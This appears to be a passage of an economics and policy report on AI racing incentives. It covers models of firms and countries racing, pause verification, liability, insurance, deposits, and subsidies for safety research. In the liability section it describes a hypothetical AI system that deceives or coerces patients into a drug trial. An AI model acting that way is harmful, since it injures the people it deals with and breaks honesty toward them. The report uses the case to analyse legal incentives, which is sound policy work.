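Most of the rules so far either bind every developer or treat the whole industry as a single lab. A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead without reducing the danger much, because a rival can build the same system a little later. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two heads of AI companies on this problem. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get.

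### How far two firms race

In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A catastrophe ends all profits. The hazard of catastrophe is a step hazard, since it disappears once both firms have stopped. It depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, so a firm that is behind doesn't reduce it by stopping.

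If its rival stands still, a firm that stops keeps its current profit for good. Advancing a little further would raise all its later profits by the same proportion, but would also put all of them at risk. It therefore goes on as long as

π′/π > λ,

where π is its yearly profit, π′ is the rate at which advancing raises that profit, and λ is the hazard. The discount rate drops out because it affects the gain and the loss equally.

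In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if its rates are read as yearly, advancing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 a year when the firms are level. Of this, 0.3 comes from having a more valuable product and 0.5 from taking customers from the rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 years.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race lasts at most 3.5 years. If one firm stops at that point, the other stops too, because it would risk more than it gains by advancing. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping. Continuing would be a loss even if its rival stood still, and a larger loss if the rival kept advancing.

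The lower bound, 1.9 years here, is when a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from advancing, so the last firm in the race has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival had made no progress. The race could end sooner only if both firms stopped at the same moment, but then either would do better by continuing alone for a while.

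| | Leading firm stops after | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Common cap that is best for the two firms | 1.0 years | 22% |
| One firm stops after 1.0 years, the other chooses | 2.3 years | 54% |
| Lower bound of the race | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Upper bound of the race | 3.5 years | 78% |

The best common cap comes so early because two firms that advance together take no customers from each other, so only the gain of 0.3 remains. A firm that stopped there alone would have about a fifth of the market and face a 54 percent chance of catastrophe. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the firm that is meant to stop first prefers to continue to the upper bound. A cap that binds both firms would make them safer and more profitable, even without counting the harm to the public.

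The results change if the danger persists after the firms stop, as a state hazard does. Stopping then avoids only further increases in risk, so a firm compares its gain with the rate at which the hazard is growing divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. In the example this ratio never exceeds 0.4, so two firms that are level would never reach the point where both want to stop. A uniformly higher hazard would prolong the race, because firms that expect a catastrophe anyway have less to lose.

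### Late news and little trust

Firms may learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. In a second example, Fudenberg and Koh set the hazard at 1 a year, twice the proportional gain from advancing, so both firms would stop immediately if each could learn without delay that the other had stopped. Each firm's payoff is worth ten years of current profit if both stop together, 1.18 years if it races until the catastrophe, and 0.74 years if it stops while its rival races on.

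If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, racing forever is an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would probably not survive long enough to see its rival follow. This threshold falls to 7 years if the hazard is 0.6. If the news arrives sooner than the threshold, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would prefer the other to stop first, which causes a delay roughly proportional to the time the news takes.

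Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops, whatever the danger. They call the other type rational. The second example gives three levels of trust, with an average detection time of two years.

| Chance that the rival is rational | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race forever in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
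| Above 17% | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows |

If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 percent. So little trust is enough to make an endless race unlikely only because the example makes racing almost worthless compared with stopping.

More transparency can discourage firms from stopping, unless it lets them detect quickly enough whether a rival has stopped. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes more than 28 months on average, two rational firms can still stop together on an agreed date, because waiting to see whether the other stopped would be too dangerous. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, waiting is less dangerous, so each firm would rather wait for proof and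 neither stops. If it takes less than 7 months, a firm can stop first because a rational rival would follow soon enough.

Slow transparency doesn't guarantee that developers will stop either, since they could still race forever when detection took longer. A government that requires companies to report what they are doing should therefore aim to receive those reports within months, or combine them with a binding date for stopping. A binding date would also stop a firm that would never stop by choice, which monitoring alone can't do.

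### When restraint can last

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up, slow down and restart whenever they like. Safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached, and the hazard grows as the firm moves further ahead of safety. The firms can race, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety.

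If the hazard is low, firms race. If it is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. In between, both are equilibria, so firms may keep racing even though each would be better off if they all paced. Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises the profits of two equally advanced firms by 5 percent a year and that safety advances at 60 percent of their top speed. Pacing, or slowing down to match safety, would then lower their profit growth by 2 percentage points a year. Both firms are better off racing unless, if they race, the risk of catastrophe would average more than about 2 percent a year, or 18 percent over ten years. Even firms that trusted each other perfectly would ignore the harm to the public, but a tax or cap that applied to both could correct this.

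Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their most capable systems until they deploy them. The longer a firm can wait between building a system and deploying it, the larger the lead it can gain before its rival responds. Monitoring only released products would therefore miss the most important advances.

### What makes labs go too fast

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses the scenario from his work on pauses to measure how much of the excess speed comes from rivalry. Three labs each choose a constant share of compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. One lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and a lab that arrives early is more likely to win it.

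A month's delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent because the money comes later, and by another 2.5 percent because the lab becomes less likely to win the prize. The lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, since two thirds of the loss falls on the other labs. It therefore accepts the delay only if slowing down would remove at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, of cumulative hazard per month. Of this threshold, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from the externality between labs and 7.5 from the contest. A rule that slowed all three labs equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged, so a month's delay would be worthwhile for the industry if it removed as little as 0.25 percent of cumulative hazard.

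| | Compute used for capability research | Development time | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds, but the prize still rewards speed | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize no longer rewards speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

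The contest and the externality between labs both contribute to the gap between the race and the common rule, and the contest's share depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing it when the labs already count the full hazard closes only another 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the average falls to 44 percent, and the externality matters more than the contest.

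Nobody has measured how much arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning the prize. Gan set the size of this effect so that labs devote half their compute to capability research, which means the contest for the prize accounts for any speed the other two causes don't explain. If some of that speed has another cause, such as overconfidence about safety, the calculation wrongly attributes it to the contest.

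One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that applies to every lab. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level under coordination, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. By the same calculation, a tax could bring about the coordinated pace if it took about 2.7 percent of each lab's expected payoff for every month the lab cut from its development time. Taxing only one lab would mainly raise the other labs' chances of winning.

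If labs published every capability finding immediately, they would also slow to the coordinated pace, because no lab could get ahead. Gan calls this the ideal form of open source but doubts that real releases come close, since labs publish late and keep some research private. His model also leaves out the benefit to foreign rivals.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

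Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. Each lab can still choose its research share, and arriving early is worth as much as before, so the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent. The audits might still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety research. Adding a promise to go slowly wouldn't help unless someone enforced it. At the coordinated pace, another month of delay removes only 0.25 percent of hazard, so every lab would gain by breaking the promise.

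This prediction follows almost directly from the assumptions, because audits cannot affect speed in the model. In practice, a bad audit report might delay a release, and the companies' regular meetings on safety standards might one day produce a common limit. Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Labs have also slowed down a little on their own, as Anthropic did when it postponed pretraining.

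### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that competitors respond to each other's speed. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited volunteers online and paired them, with each person playing a technology company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half.

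If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, worth two pence, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2 units. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

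From the second round on, 338 players made 2,888 decisions. They chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for the predictions they made before the experiment that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

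The players at 90 percent took a surprising amount of risk. A player who always chose Unsafe against someone who always chose Safe would win a race of average length but keep only about 12 units on average, compared with 59 if both played Safe.

The clearest pattern is that players copied each other. Players who had just chosen Safe had almost twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were behind were less likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had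 failed, so the results need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Volunteers playing for at most £5 are a limited stand-in for firms. They can show that people tend to respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, and company leaders may well do the same. But a company decides over months, with engineers, lawyers and investors, and it can negotiate with its rivals. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk the same people would have taken without one. It therefore gives no estimate of how strongly competition affects real labs.

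### Agreements between countries

A rule that covers every developer in one country still leaves foreign developers free to continue. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause agreed between a leading country and one six months behind it. Both stop capability research but continue safety research, and each worries that the other will secretly continue capability research too.

If the follower cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen technology. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that waits a year before cheating needs only 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. The leader has to discover the breach and respond before the follower catches up.

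In Gan's numerical example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds but 1 if it is caught in time, because the other country then restarts its own program. Cheating is therefore no better than complying if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32 percent. When there is less time to respond, inspectors have to find breaches at a higher monthly rate to maintain that chance. Neither country would pay for a monthly rate above 0.056, because the inspections would cost it more than it gains from the agreement.

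| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monthly detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

The agreement holds for 18.9 months. It would last until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, and would fail from the start if they cost twice as much. Verified safety research by both countries extends it to month 25.5. The five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed between the United States and China would need much better terms than these. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would remove the cause of the shrinking response time.

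The main benefit of a verified agreement is that it allows a longer pause. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the chance is 29 percent, only slightly higher than the 27 percent if both pause. The leader can't pause alone for longer without being overtaken, but a joint pause can last 24 months, which lowers the chance to 7 percent. Most of the agreement's benefit therefore comes in its second year, when it becomes hardest to enforce. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes development safely. If the follower must also go through the dangerous stage, the chance after a joint 24-month pause is 79 percent.

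Gan made up the national payoffs that determine his dates. He also assumes that a country gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the other's frozen technology. In his scenario, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader would still reach the final level of capability first after restarting. If only reaching the final level first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat, and the agreement could last longer than Gan calculates.

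## Liability for harms too large to pay

The taxes, caps and inspections described so far require officials to judge a danger before anything goes wrong. Liability requires officials to know less, because a court can wait for the harm and then make the company pay for it. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, counts this as an advantage over a tax, since the company, not the state, works out the expected harm when deciding which precautions are worth taking. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the core problem of advanced AI. He was replying to three writers who see it mostly as a stopgap until governments introduce proper regulation.

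### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Suppose a company with assets of $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is $10 billion. The company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. A $2 billion precaution that halves the risk would save society $5 billion but the company only $0.25 billion, so the company rejects it. Only a company with at least $400 billion to lose would buy it.

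The company has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. A measure that cut the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion would have an expected value of $9 billion to society but none to the company, which would be bankrupt either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a system that kills one million people. Once the damages exceed what the company and its insurers can pay, further deaths cost the company nothing. Optimism weakens the incentive further, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. A company that thinks the risk is 0.1 percent expects to pay $50 million.

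A negligence rule helps a little, because a company that takes the required care owes nothing. The company would refuse a $0.4 billion precaution under strict liability, where taking it saves $0.25 billion, but accept it under negligence, where taking it saves the full $0.5 billion. It would refuse a $2 billion precaution under either rule.

Shavell's reasons to prefer regulation to liability include inability to pay and the chance that nobody will sue. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), these problems keep liability from reducing risk by the right amount, but regulation also falls short because officials know too little about the risk.

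Since liability and regulation fail for different reasons, a government may want both. In his 2011 model, Shavell would use liability in full and add a tax only to make up for lawsuits that nobody brings. If we extend the tax to cover damages that a company can't pay, the company in the example would expect to pay $0.5 billion in damages and owe $9.5 billion in tax. The tax would be 95 percent of the total, and officials would again have to estimate the danger to set it. They would also have to lower the tax to $4.75 billion if the company took the precaution, because otherwise the company would still have no reason to do so.

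### Punitive damages after a near miss

Weil wants courts to make a company pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still can, in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and they fall ill and sue. The company was lucky that the system's misalignment came to light through a smaller harm, and Weil would make it pay for the larger risk it took.

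The punitive damages for one plaintiff would be

N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A).

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate in practice, estimated as of when the company trained or released the system. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm the company could have expected to cause. The elasticity E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10 percent. E_A is the average of this elasticity across all compensable harms.

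For the company in the example, N is $10 billion. Suppose there is also a 50 percent chance of a smaller accident that injures 100 patients, each of whom loses $1 million. C_T is then $50 million. If all the injuries have the same elasticity, each patient gets $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $20 billion. At a 50 percent chance, the company expects to pay $10 billion, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe. It now has good reason to buy the $2 billion precaution.

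Damages are larger in the most revealing cases because they are weighted by elasticity. If half of the compensable harm had an elasticity of 1 and half had 0.2, the average would be 0.6. A patient in the first group would get $333 million and one in the second $67 million, but the total would be the same as if all the elasticities were equal.

To estimate N, Weil suggests that evaluators study separate routes to a catastrophe and add up the expected harm from each. If a system has a 10 percent chance of being able to cause a $1 trillion disaster by one route, and a 5 percent chance of causing it if able, that route adds $5 billion to N. Two such routes give the $10 billion in the example. The sum is a minimum, because evaluators may miss other routes. They can use the accident to decide which routes to study, but must not raise their estimates because it happened, since the company didn't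 know about it at the time.

All this works only if a smaller accident is likely enough to happen before a catastrophe. The less likely that accident is, the larger the damages have to be, and the sooner they exceed what the company owns. The table leaves out ordinary compensation and assumes that the $2 billion precaution halves the chances of both the accident and the catastrophe.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Punitive damages if it happens | What the company expects to pay | What the precaution saves it |
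|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 20% | $50 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 5% | $200 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion |

The company takes the precaution in the first three rows but not in the last, where it is in the same position as at the start. Weil also suggests at one point in his post that juries could measure C_T by the harm a system has actually done. The awards would then add up to $10 billion however unlikely the accident was, and a company with a 10 percent chance of an accident would expect to pay only $1 billion.

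Extinction is harder still to cover through liability. Weil gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so the expected harm is $80 billion. The company couldn't pay that much in damages even if a smaller accident were certain to come first.

A company may also find it cheaper to prevent the warning than the catastrophe. Suppose a filter cuts the chance of the smaller accident from 20 to 2 percent but does nothing about the catastrophe. A court would now have to award $500 billion, of which the company could pay only a tenth, so its expected damages fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. The filter saves the company $9 billion, while the precaution that reduces the risk of catastrophe saves it $5 billion. Weil acknowledges this danger in a comment on *Tort law can play an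 important role in mitigating AI risk*, and replies that the formula should put heavy weight on elasticity. But in the formula above, the elasticities only divide the damages among plaintiffs, so they don't remove the incentive.

In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. He also thinks courts couldn't hold a lab responsible for provoking its rivals to go faster.

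Trout (2024) raises further objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Harms correlated with a catastrophe may be hard to find, and juries would probably estimate the correlation inconsistently. Companies might respond to such an unclear signal by hiring better lawyers instead of making safer systems.

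### Compulsory insurance and a government backstop

A government can instead require companies to arrange the money beforehand. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapts the rules for nuclear power to developers of the most capable AI models. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Exclusive liability means that victims couldn't sue other companies as well, which reduces litigation and makes it easier for insurers to offer large policies. Trout would also cap the developers' liability, because unlimited cover is expected to be too expensive.

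The insurance has to be compulsory, because full cover for the $1 trillion risk would cost the company at least $10 billion and relieve it of only $0.5 billion in expected damages. Trout adds that the developers who get ahead are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. A premium is a definite cost they must pay now, whatever they believe about the future.

The cap could, however, leave developers with too little reason to take precautions. Trout thinks that raising it far above about $200 billion would reduce how much developers do without making them more careful. But in the example, a $200 billion cap would give a premium of about $2 billion, so halving the risk would save the company $1 billion, less than the $2 billion cost of the precaution. The cap would have to be $400 billion for the savings to cover that cost. A higher cap could also be useful if it made developers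 do less, since the externality already leads them to do too much.

Insurers must also be able to recognise a good precaution, or the premium won't fall when a company takes one. Because they have no record of past AI catastrophes, Trout expects them to model how a catastrophe could happen, inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Competing insurers might each leave this work to the others, but the risk is so large that they would almost certainly have to pool their resources.

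American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on third-party liability cover in nuclear power. It sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. Another insurer, which the power companies own jointly, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When a company once ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

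These examples show that insurers and industry bodies can influence how companies behave, but not how much of nuclear safety is due to insurance, because government inspectors also inspected the same plants. Nuclear engineers could also study similar reactors for decades, whereas a new AI model may be out of date within months. Trout presents insurance as an addition to regulation. Weil also wants insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a notice for one of his talks at Harvard College (2026).

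For risks that no insurer could cover, Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort. The government already plays this role to some extent, since voters would expect it to help the victims of a major disaster. Developers would have to join the program if they trained a model using more than a certain amount of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), and they would pay a risk-based fee for each training run.

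Trout wants to avoid a mistake in the nuclear program, which calculated each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed rate. An operator could reduce the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely. For AI, the government would set fees using regular surveys of experts and developers about the risks, and it would reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. If they expect 20 percent of the others to put a risk at 1 in 100, and 30 percent do, that answer earns a bonus. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so an honest answer is usually the most likely to earn the bonus, provided that most other people answer honestly. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when it sets that developer's fee.

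If the estimates were accurate, the company in the example would pay $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so it would take the precaution. But if the fee depended only on compute, the measure Trout recommends, it would have the same flaw as the nuclear fee. A government couldn't compensate anyone after extinction either. For that risk, the program is in effect a Pigouvian tax, and it loses the main advantage of liability, which is that the state needn't estimate the expected harm.

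### Deposits before deployment

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) also proposes collecting the money early, but as a deposit. In the model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human mental work. The example values here are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of AGI if it is aligned | Grows over time |
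| S | Share of V that goes to the player who doesn't deploy first | 0 |
| τ | Time spent on safety research before deployment | 4.6 years |
| λ | How quickly that research improves safety | 0.5 a year |
| π | Chance that the AGI is aligned, 1 − e^(−λτ) | 90 percent |
| I | Cost of deployment, which the leader can't recover | $90 billion |
| D | Loss to each player if the AGI is misaligned | $10 trillion |

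The player who deploys first, the leader, expects

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other player, the follower, expects

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds

I/((1 − 2S)π),

which is $100 billion in the example. At that point the leader expects to lose $1 trillion, but it would lose just as much by letting its rival deploy. A player with no rival would wait until V reached about $1.2 trillion, and a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until it reached $2.3 trillion. Tan calls the range between $100 billion and $1.2 trillion the "suicide region". It grows with D, because a worse catastrophe raises the second figure and leaves the first where it was.

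This result depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, where both firms can stop, greater danger can end the race.

A fine due only after extinction wouldn't change the leader's payoff, because nobody would be left to collect it, so the threshold stays at $100 billion. Tan therefore wants the leader to hand over capital before it deploys, through an account with an independent custodian or a catastrophe bond (a fund in a separate company that pays out after a defined event). The leader would forfeit this deposit, D_private, if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. Only the leader can lose the deposit, so it doesn't cancel out.

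Tan's equation doesn't quite match this description. It charges the leader only if the AGI is misaligned, which happens with probability 1 − π. With S at zero, the threshold is then

(I + (1 − π)D_private)/π.

If the leader loses the deposit for any uncertified deployment, as Tan's text says, the threshold is

(I + D_private)/π.

| Rule | Value of V at which the leader deploys without a certificate |
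|---|---|
| No liability | $100 billion |
| $100 billion due only after extinction | $100 billion |
| $100 billion deposit, lost if the AGI is misaligned | $111 billion |
| $100 billion deposit, lost for any uncertified deployment | $211 billion |
| The planner's choice | $2,322 billion |

The difference affects how large the deposit has to be. By Tan's equation, only a deposit of 2D, or $20 trillion, would raise the leader's threshold to the planner's, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 2(1 − π)D, or $2 trillion, is enough. A smaller deposit still helps, but it may not restrain a leader that is close to a large prize. If V has reached $1 trillion, the leader would forfeit any deposit below $810 billion to stay ahead of its rival.

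A leader with a certificate gets its deposit back, so its threshold for deployment is still $100 billion. The public's protection therefore depends on which systems auditors certify. If they approve systems with a 10 percent chance of misalignment, the deposit achieves very little. Westover's doubts about whether auditors can judge dangerous models also apply here.

Tan would combine deposits with a treaty that shares the prize, V, since a follower that gets part of it has less reason to race. Without a deposit, the follower in the example would need about 48 percent of V to raise the leader's threshold to the planner's. Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise both players' estimates of D. Weil's punitive damages would fall on only one company, so in Tan's model they could slow it down.

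### Liability or a ban on research

Governments could also ban a technology once they learn that it is harmful. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares bans with liability and a tax when scientists choose between two technologies and people discover harm only by using them. Once one technology has proved harmful, liability for actual harm does at least as well as a tax on the known harm, and the tax does at least as well as a ban on use. A ban on research does worst.

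Suppose the first version of a technology earns a business $10 million and does $15 million of harm to others. An improved version would earn $20 million and do the same harm. A ban on research leaves the business using the first version, and society loses $5 million. A ban on use prevents this loss but removes any reason to develop the improved version. A $15 million tax stops the use of the first version and still rewards scientists for developing the improved version, which would bring society a net gain of $5 million.

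In Gans's model, liability can do better than the tax because the government can tax only harms it has already discovered. If the rival technology has an undiscovered 30 percent chance of doing $15 million of harm, businesses pay no tax on it and ignore an expected cost of $4.5 million. The tax can then push too much research towards that technology. Under liability, businesses would count $3 million of the expected cost, even if they could pay no more than the $10 million the technology earns them.

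In Gans's main case, an injurer can always pay at least half of the harm, whereas the company with $50 billion could pay only a twentieth. He also finds a stronger case for bans when the harm exceeds even the improved technology's benefits. His ranking is therefore a good argument for liability when harms are about as large as the benefits, but it doesn't apply to extinction.

### What happened when liability rose for medical implants

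Critics of liability often argue that it discourages innovation. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies a case in which it did. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products caused widespread problems. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had the money to pay. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Implants brought such suppliers little revenue, and a growing number stopped selling to implant makers.

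Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices. Implant patenting by US firms also fell relative to that by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so a general loss of interest in implants is unlikely to explain the whole decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that didn't design or make the implants from liability, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

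Liability doesn't always have this effect. Two earlier large-sample studies, one of them also by Galasso and Luo, found that greater liability led on average to more research spending or more patents, partly because it rewards safer designs. Galasso and Luo's later paper on medical devices, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits slowed the introduction of new products in the affected category but didn't slow patenting, and that they seemed to lead firms to develop safer devices.

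Like implant makers, small AI developers depend on large suppliers. A chip maker or cloud company that had to pay for a bankrupt customer's accident might stop serving risky start-ups, including those that work on safety. Trout's exclusive liability would prevent this by protecting suppliers, as Congress protected implant suppliers in 1998. But suppliers may be the only companies with enough money to pay once a developer is bankrupt, so the insurance has to be large enough to cover what they would have paid.

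## Subsidising safety research as a global public good

Liability gives a company a reason to make its own systems safer, but not to share what it learns with its rivals. Yet much of the benefit of safety research comes from sharing. A test that catches a model deceiving its users can protect the customers of every lab that adopts it, and copying it costs almost nothing. If the test prevents a catastrophe, it also protects people in countries that have no AI labs. Economists call something a global public good when it benefits every country, including those that did not pay for it. Countries and companies tend to spend too little on such goods, because each pays the whole cost of its contribution but gets only part of the benefit.

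### Ten countries and one body of research

As an invented example, suppose ten identical countries rely on the same safety research. If they spend a total of G billion dollars on it, each values the protection at v·ln G, where v is $20 billion and ln is the natural logarithm. Another dollar of research is then worth 20/G dollars to each country, which falls as total spending grows.

A country acting alone pays for another dollar of research only if it gets at least a dollar's worth of protection. The countries therefore stop at a total of $20 billion, where 20/G equals 1. At that point another dollar is still worth $10 to the ten countries together. The joint optimum is $200 billion, where 10 × 20/G equals 1.

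| | Total research | Cost to each country | Net value to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country decides alone | $20 billion | $2 billion | $57.9 billion |
| Joint optimum | $200 billion | $20 billion | $86.0 billion |
| Nine countries pay $20 billion each, one pays nothing | $180 billion | Nothing, for the one that left | $103.9 billion, for the one that left |

Compared with a world with $1 billion of research, every country gains $28 billion from the joint optimum, but each could gain another $18 billion by leaving the others to pay.

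A 90 percent matching subsidy closes the gap if the nine other countries fund it, each paying 10 cents per dollar of research. The country doing the research then pays the remaining 10 cents, so it continues until 20/G has fallen to 0.10, which happens at $200 billion. If the subsidy instead comes from a common fund to which all ten countries contribute equally, the country doing the research also pays a tenth of its own subsidy. An extra dollar of research then costs it 19 cents, and the total stops at about $105 billion.

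The optimum is ten times the unaided total because the value of research rises with the logarithm of G. If it rose with the square root of G instead, the optimum would be a hundred times the unaided total.

### Unequal countries, a dominant lab and secrecy

Real countries differ in size and in how much they have to lose. Suppose one country values research at 110·ln G and the other nine at 10·ln G each, so that the joint optimum is still $200 billion. If each country decides alone, the large one funds all of the research, spending $110 billion, which leaves a much smaller gap than before. The others fund nothing, because another dollar of research is then worth only 9 cents to each of them.

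A single matching rate no longer works, because the large country needs a 45 percent subsidy and the small ones need 95 percent. If an outside donor offered every country 90 percent, the large country would fund $1,100 billion of research, more than five times the optimum.

A dominant lab resembles the large country, though on a smaller scale. In the report's first example, a lab's owners bore 1 percent of the loss from a catastrophe. If all lab owners together get the same share of the $200 billion·ln G that research is worth to society, ten equal labs would fund $0.2 billion of research between them. A single lab would fund $2 billion, because it has no rivals to leave the work to. That is still only 1 percent of the optimum, and the lab would need a 99 percent subsidy to fund the rest. The government would also be negotiating with the only company that could do the work, and the company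 would know the costs far better than the government did.

If each of the ten identical countries keeps its findings secret, it can use only its own research, so it spends $20 billion. Total spending is then $200 billion, which equals the joint optimum, but the countries have paid for the same discoveries ten times. Each ends up with a net value of $39.9 billion, less than it would get if the countries shared a total of $20 billion of research. High total spending can therefore accompany a poor outcome, and a subsidy for secret research would mostly pay for duplication.

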